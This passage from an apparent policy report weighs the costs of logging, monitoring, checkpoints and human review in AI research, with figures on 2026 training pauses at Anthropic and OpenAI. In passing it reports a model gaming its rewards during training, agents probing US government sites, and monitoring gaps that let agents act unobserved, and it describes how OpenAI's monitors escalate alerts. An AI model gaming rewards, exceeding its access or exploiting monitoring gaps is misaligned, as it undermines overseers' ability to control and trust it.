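The METR author supports the idea but concedes that it would essentially wipe out the companies' intellectual property. Competitors would get for nothing the methods that investors have paid for. A government could compensate the companies or let them earn money from products, but the companies would have less reason to pay for the next discovery. People who want AI to slow down may accept slower research, though it would also delay useful discoveries.

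The US would also give up much of its lead over China. Supporters can answer that a lead is worth less if neither country can control what it builds, and that a joint agreement would make a lead less necessary. That answer depends on the agreement lasting. If China left after two years, it would keep everything it had learned.

Dangerous methods could spread beyond both countries. Clymer and colleagues want strict security partly because thieves could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without a skilled workforce. Under Plan A, nobody would need to steal the training code. The locked weights would offer some protection. Plan A's limits on computing power would also help, since training methods are of little use without enough chips, but a much more efficient method would weaken this second protection. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that spreading AI can also strengthen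 defences and make power less concentrated, and they are unsure whether the benefits or the harms are larger.

Sharing research only with governments and a few rival laboratories would reduce this danger, but fewer people would look for problems. The METR author expects the world to settle for a more limited arrangement that relies on third-party auditors and embedded evaluators, and considers that a real loss.

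### Undoing a step and keeping a choice open

In these proposals, reversibility often refers to two different things. One is restoring an earlier technical state, as when a company returns to a checkpoint. The other is keeping a policy choice open, so that a government or company still has the information, tools and agreements it would need to slow down.

| Proposal | Reversing a technical step | Keeping a policy choice open |
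|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Measures how long faults go unnoticed | Data for deciding whether to intervene |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Left open | Tools for an international slowdown |
| IFP | Concentrates on harms that are irreversible | Thresholds, verification and plans for moving resources |
| Clymer and colleagues | Restricts or shuts down suspicious agents | Early warnings to governments |
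| Bodkin and colleagues | Rolls back affected releases after repeated failures | Stops development until people understand the work |
| OpenAI | Automatically pauses a run before it causes harm | A safety review before each stage |
| Plan A | Depends on the rules that the countries agree | Joint bans on research that they consider too dangerous |

In the table, only Bodkin and colleagues explicitly ask for a rollback, but they apply it to releases. OpenAI, like Clymer and colleagues, would only pause a run or shut down an agent, which does not restore an earlier state.

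A company that has kept every checkpoint may still feel unable to return to last year's model, because it believes it would lose its customers to rivals that did not go back. International coordination of the kind the letter requests could ease this pressure, but companies would still need to have kept the checkpoints and datasets required to go back.

Some policy choices depend on technical ones. Suppose several countries agree to ban a training method after discovering that it makes models deceptive. They can stop new training runs the same day, but companies can replace the models already trained this way only if they kept versions from before the method was used. OpenAI had that option when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It hoped to return to the same base model and train it differently, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes.

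Plan A would keep a joint slowdown possible by means of a disclosure that nobody could reverse.

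## Costs to developers and to the speed of research

Under Plan A, AI companies would lose nearly all their trade secrets. More modest requirements, such as logs, backups and approvals, are less burdensome, but they still use machine time, storage and staff time, reduce secrecy and slow work down. Reliable figures exist for only some of these burdens.

| Cost | Best available figure | What is missing |
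|---|---|---|
| Machine time | Monitoring at OpenAI takes roughly 20% of the computing used by the work it covers | Comparable figures from other companies |
| Storage | About 47 terabytes for the weights in 360 checkpoints of a 65-billion-parameter model | The total for one company's logs, datasets and resumable checkpoints |
| Staff time | The load on each code reviewer doubled at one software company | Hours of review at an AI company |
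| Secrecy | None | What a rival gains from a disclosed record |
| Delay | Pauses of between 11 days and several weeks in 2026 | The cost in money or lost progress |

Recording alone causes little delay. A layer in front of an agent's tools adds about 8.3 milliseconds to a request that took the model seconds to write. Monitoring is more expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is the source of the 20% figure and adds that the cost varies a lot between kinds of work. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more computing power. Much of the money therefore goes on automated screening that saves people from reading harmless records. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who must pause the work unless they establish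 within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### Why human review dominates

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Agents can do 90 days' worth of it ten times faster, and the remaining ten days, mostly review and approval, stay at human speed. The project now takes 10 + 9 = 19 days. In general, if a share h of the work stays at human speed and the rest runs s times faster, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

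1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

With h = 0.1 and s = 10, the factor is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Even infinitely fast agents could not finish the project in less than ten days.

Extra human work also slows a project more than extra machine work. If a company with no spare chips added monitoring at OpenAI's 20%, the agents' work would take 10.8 days instead of nine, and the speedup factor would fall from 5.3 to 4.8. If it instead added another ten days of human review, the project would take 29 days and the factor would fall to 3.4.

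This assumes the steps happen one after another. A company can let agents start the next project while people review the last one, but that only helps until the reviewers have no time left. A company that can finish a project in a fifth of the time will probably start more projects, each needing ten days of review.

The scale of current research makes this worse. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. If each finished one run an hour, and people had to approve some of the actions, the work would come to

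30,000 runs × 1.57 approvals × 2 minutes = 94,200 minutes, or 1,570 person-hours

every hour. The company would need 1,570 people approving requests at any moment, or about 6,600 full-time staff to cover nights and weekends.

Only the number of agents comes from an AI company. The hourly run and the two minutes are assumptions, and the 1.57 comes from Waghmare and Sufi's analysis of older office and customer-service tests, not research work. The true rate could be much lower if research agents spend hours editing their own copies of code, or much higher if they launch a job every few minutes. If each run lasted eight hours, the total would fall to about 196 person-hours per hour. But two minutes is too short for some requests, such as working out what a lower filter threshold would do to a dataset.

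Reviewing only the actions a monitor blocks takes far less staff time. Anthropic's monitor blocked more than 21,000 actions in August. At two minutes each, checking them all would take about 700 hours, or roughly four people working full time for the month. This is probably why companies prefer monitors to approvals, though people then never see the actions the monitor wrongly allows.

### When output outgrows review

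The best field evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers at an ordinary software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and it reached the goal after ten months. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with.

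The company kept up by relying less on human review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote roughly three reviews with comments a month, but approved about twice as many changes without comment as before.

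The code did not obviously get worse. Developers merged nearly the same share of changes and did not reverse a larger share afterwards. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that becomes hard to maintain. The bad filter in the invented case would have looked fine on both measures for 20 days. They also regard the company as close to a best case for AI tools, so its growth in output is closer to an upper limit than an average.

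*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies what happens to the extra code. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, and matches those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. With autocomplete and both kinds of agent, the number of saved changes rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%.

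Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, and that neither can easily replace the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25, where 0 would mean not at all. For a single stage that gives equal weight to AI output X and human effort H, this means a final output of

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

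If H stays at 1 and X doubles from 1 to 2, Y rises by 21%. If X rises tenfold instead, Y rises by 26%, and further increases in X add almost nothing. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows why more agents don't help much if the number of reviewers stays the same.

The gap could have causes other than review. A team that releases monthly may put more into each release, and some of the extra software may not have been worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on most of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Their data come mainly from public projects, so they are weak evidence about research inside AI companies.

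Evidence from AI developers' public code is mixed on whether AI-written changes get less human review. Bodkin and colleagues studied 224 organisations and found that AI-written pull requests were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when they weighted the figures by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat its code. But for contributors they class as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people made with AI had no outside review or comment. Some of these projects may have had nobody else to review the code, but that would not explain why changes from people with little ownership of the code were merged faster than those from core members.

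The same problem has occurred in training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring the company was creating reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks its models practise on, faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide on each one, and faults began to appear faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use.

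### What stopping cost in 2026

When checks fall too far behind, a company can stop the work until the checks catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026, sometimes before an incident and sometimes after one.

| Start | Company | What it stopped or moved | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview | From an earlier checkpoint |
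| April | Anthropic | All changes to its production training environments | After roughly a month |
| April | Anthropic | Most new product features; moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Most teams by early summer |
| July | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models for release; its largest planned run for longer | Largest run on 28 August |
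| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and, briefly, internal ones; higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Mostly by 31 August |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 1 October |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | January at the earliest |

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, after the largest had restarted. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company expected to have to pause again.

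OpenAI's September pause in frontier model training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

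Anthropic's November delay of model training did not follow an incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company wanted to address safety and security concerns first. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved to safety-related teams, more than 100 other employees were following, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The company had raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing 11 days before the announcement, so it could probably afford to wait more easily than a smaller rival.

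None of these accounts gives a figure for the cost. It is also unclear what the companies did with the idle chips in the meantime, or how much this will delay the next models. Both companies continued smaller experiments, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects these to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it.

Most of this resulted from adding safeguards late. The February rollback lost only three days because staff noticed within days that the model was gaming its rewards, and they had a checkpoint from before it learned to. Without the checkpoint, they would have had to restart the run or accept the behavior. Those three days aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's weeks, because reward gaming in one training run is a much smaller problem than an intrusion into another company.

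### Secrets and personal data in the logs

A log that lets an auditor reconstruct a training run could help a rival repeat it. Companies guard even fairly ordinary records. The software company in He and colleagues' study provided its code-review history on condition that the researchers did not name it, and they cannot share the data. An AI company's logs would also contain its training methods and failed experiments, and rivals who saw them could avoid repeating the failures.

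The logs also record what individual developers do. From them, He and colleagues could tell in which months each developer had used AI and how heavily, and they also had anonymised job roles for about 91% of current employees. Records of approvals would let a manager see which engineers approve everything within seconds. An investigator might need that information, but staff who expect their manager to use it against them may discuss difficult decisions by phone to avoid leaving a written record.

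Attackers can also use logs to find gaps in monitoring. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions without being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Publishing the details before the repair would have given attackers instructions, but the delay meant that outsiders relied for months on monitoring with a gap in it.

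Keeping records for a long time can also conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have it erased. Yet developers may need old records because a fault may surface only after many months. A company can reduce the conflict by keeping records of actions, times and approvals for years and deleting the text of prompts sooner. It can also encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key when it has to delete the data, which makes the copies in old backups unreadable too.

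If the log keeps the hash of a deleted email address, someone could recover the address by hashing a list of likely addresses and looking for a match. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the address before hashing it, then deleting the number along with the address. Before it deletes anything, the company should decide which fields investigators need.

### Whether openness calms a race

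Companies often worry that a rival will use whatever they disclose to get ahead. Disclosure could also reduce competitive pressure, since a company may be more willing to slow down if it can see that its rival has. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model of two firms. Each earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. While either firm continues development, a disaster could permanently end both firms' income. A firm can stop at any time but can never restart.

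If its rival's technology stands still at level t, a firm that has also reached t gains from going further as long as

g(t) > λ(t)

where g(t) is the proportional rise in its profits from further development and λ(t) is the rate at which disaster strikes. For example, if another month of development would raise profits by 3% and carries a 1% risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the gain falls below 1%, it would rather stop, provided that its rival does too. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past this point, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow.

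If each firm is slow to learn whether its rival has stopped, stopping first is much riskier, and both may continue until disaster strikes. Faster detection removes that outcome but tempts each firm to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

The result also depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that its rival is rational and not a type that never stops. With low trust, the firms always race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. With intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. In this intermediate case, somewhat faster detection can make an early stop impossible, because a firm then loses little by waiting for proof, but still faster detection makes an early stop possible again.

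In his newsletter *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes that a slowdown would need both shared information and tools to verify it, much as nuclear arms control did. This is a fair reading, but the model also implies that a half-finished verification system could do harm.

The model concerns whether a firm can see that a rival has stopped, so it supports verified reports of pauses much more than the publication of training methods, which could help a rival catch up. Real pauses are also reversible, as OpenAI's 11-day pause in September shows. In a later model by the same economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate, and there is a risk of disaster only when capabilities get ahead of safety. Slowing down is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal capabilities until release. This is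 an argument for reporting on internal models, though neither paper tests its predictions on real companies.

### What the records save

Good records also save time, because staff find faults sooner and repeat less work. During Anthropic's freeze in April, staff flagged problems in over 10% of the environments in its production mix, which would otherwise have kept using training time. Organised records can make review faster too, as the small test of DiscoveryAgent suggested.

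A company can estimate whether records are worth their cost. Suppose a training run takes 100 days, and its records and checkpoints cost as much as one more day of training. A fault found late sets the team back 11 days if it can return to a clean checkpoint and 100 days if it has to start again. The records and checkpoints save 89 days per fault, so they are worth their cost if the chance of such a fault is above 1 in 89, or about 1.1%.

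The same calculation is less favourable to human review. Suppose reviews add ten days to the run and always prevent the fault. Without a clean checkpoint, preventing the fault saves 100 days, so reviews are worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 10%. With a checkpoint, it saves only 11 days, so the chance would have to be above 91%. These numbers are invented and leave out harm to anyone outside the company, but they show that a company needs less review beforehand if it can undo a mistake quickly.

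### Ways to reduce the burden

| Method | What it saves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Review scaled to reversibility | Approvals for actions that the company can easily undo | A chance to stop changes that are easy to reverse but have bad consequences, such as the looser filter |
| Automatic capture | Time that staff would spend writing records | Reasons and decisions that never pass through the software |
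| AI reviewers | Most routine reading | Independent judgement, especially if the same model wrote the work |
| One approval for a whole plan | Repeated interruptions | Control over details that change along the way |
| Exemptions for small developers | Fixed costs that weigh most on small companies | Records from companies whose agents may be just as capable |

Automatic capture is the easiest measure to recommend, since nobody has to stop working and the main extra burden is protecting more data. Scaling review to reversibility also makes sense, but sorting actions into classes doesn't reduce approvals enough. A system that already did this still needed 1.57 approvals per run. Developers have to change the work so that fewer actions need approval, for example by giving agents copies of datasets and holding their external messages in an outbox. Ten reviewers on duty could handle 30,000 runs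 an hour only if the company needed no more than one two-minute approval per 100 runs.

Exemptions for small companies need more care. If a company of 50 people needs five of them for records and review, that is a tenth of its staff, while a company of 5,000 might need only 50, or 1%. California's law therefore exempts smaller developers from most of its duties. But a small company can rent the same agents as a large one and give them the same access to the internet. A narrower exemption could free it from publishing frameworks and undergoing yearly audits but still require it to keep logs, which its software can mostly do automatically.
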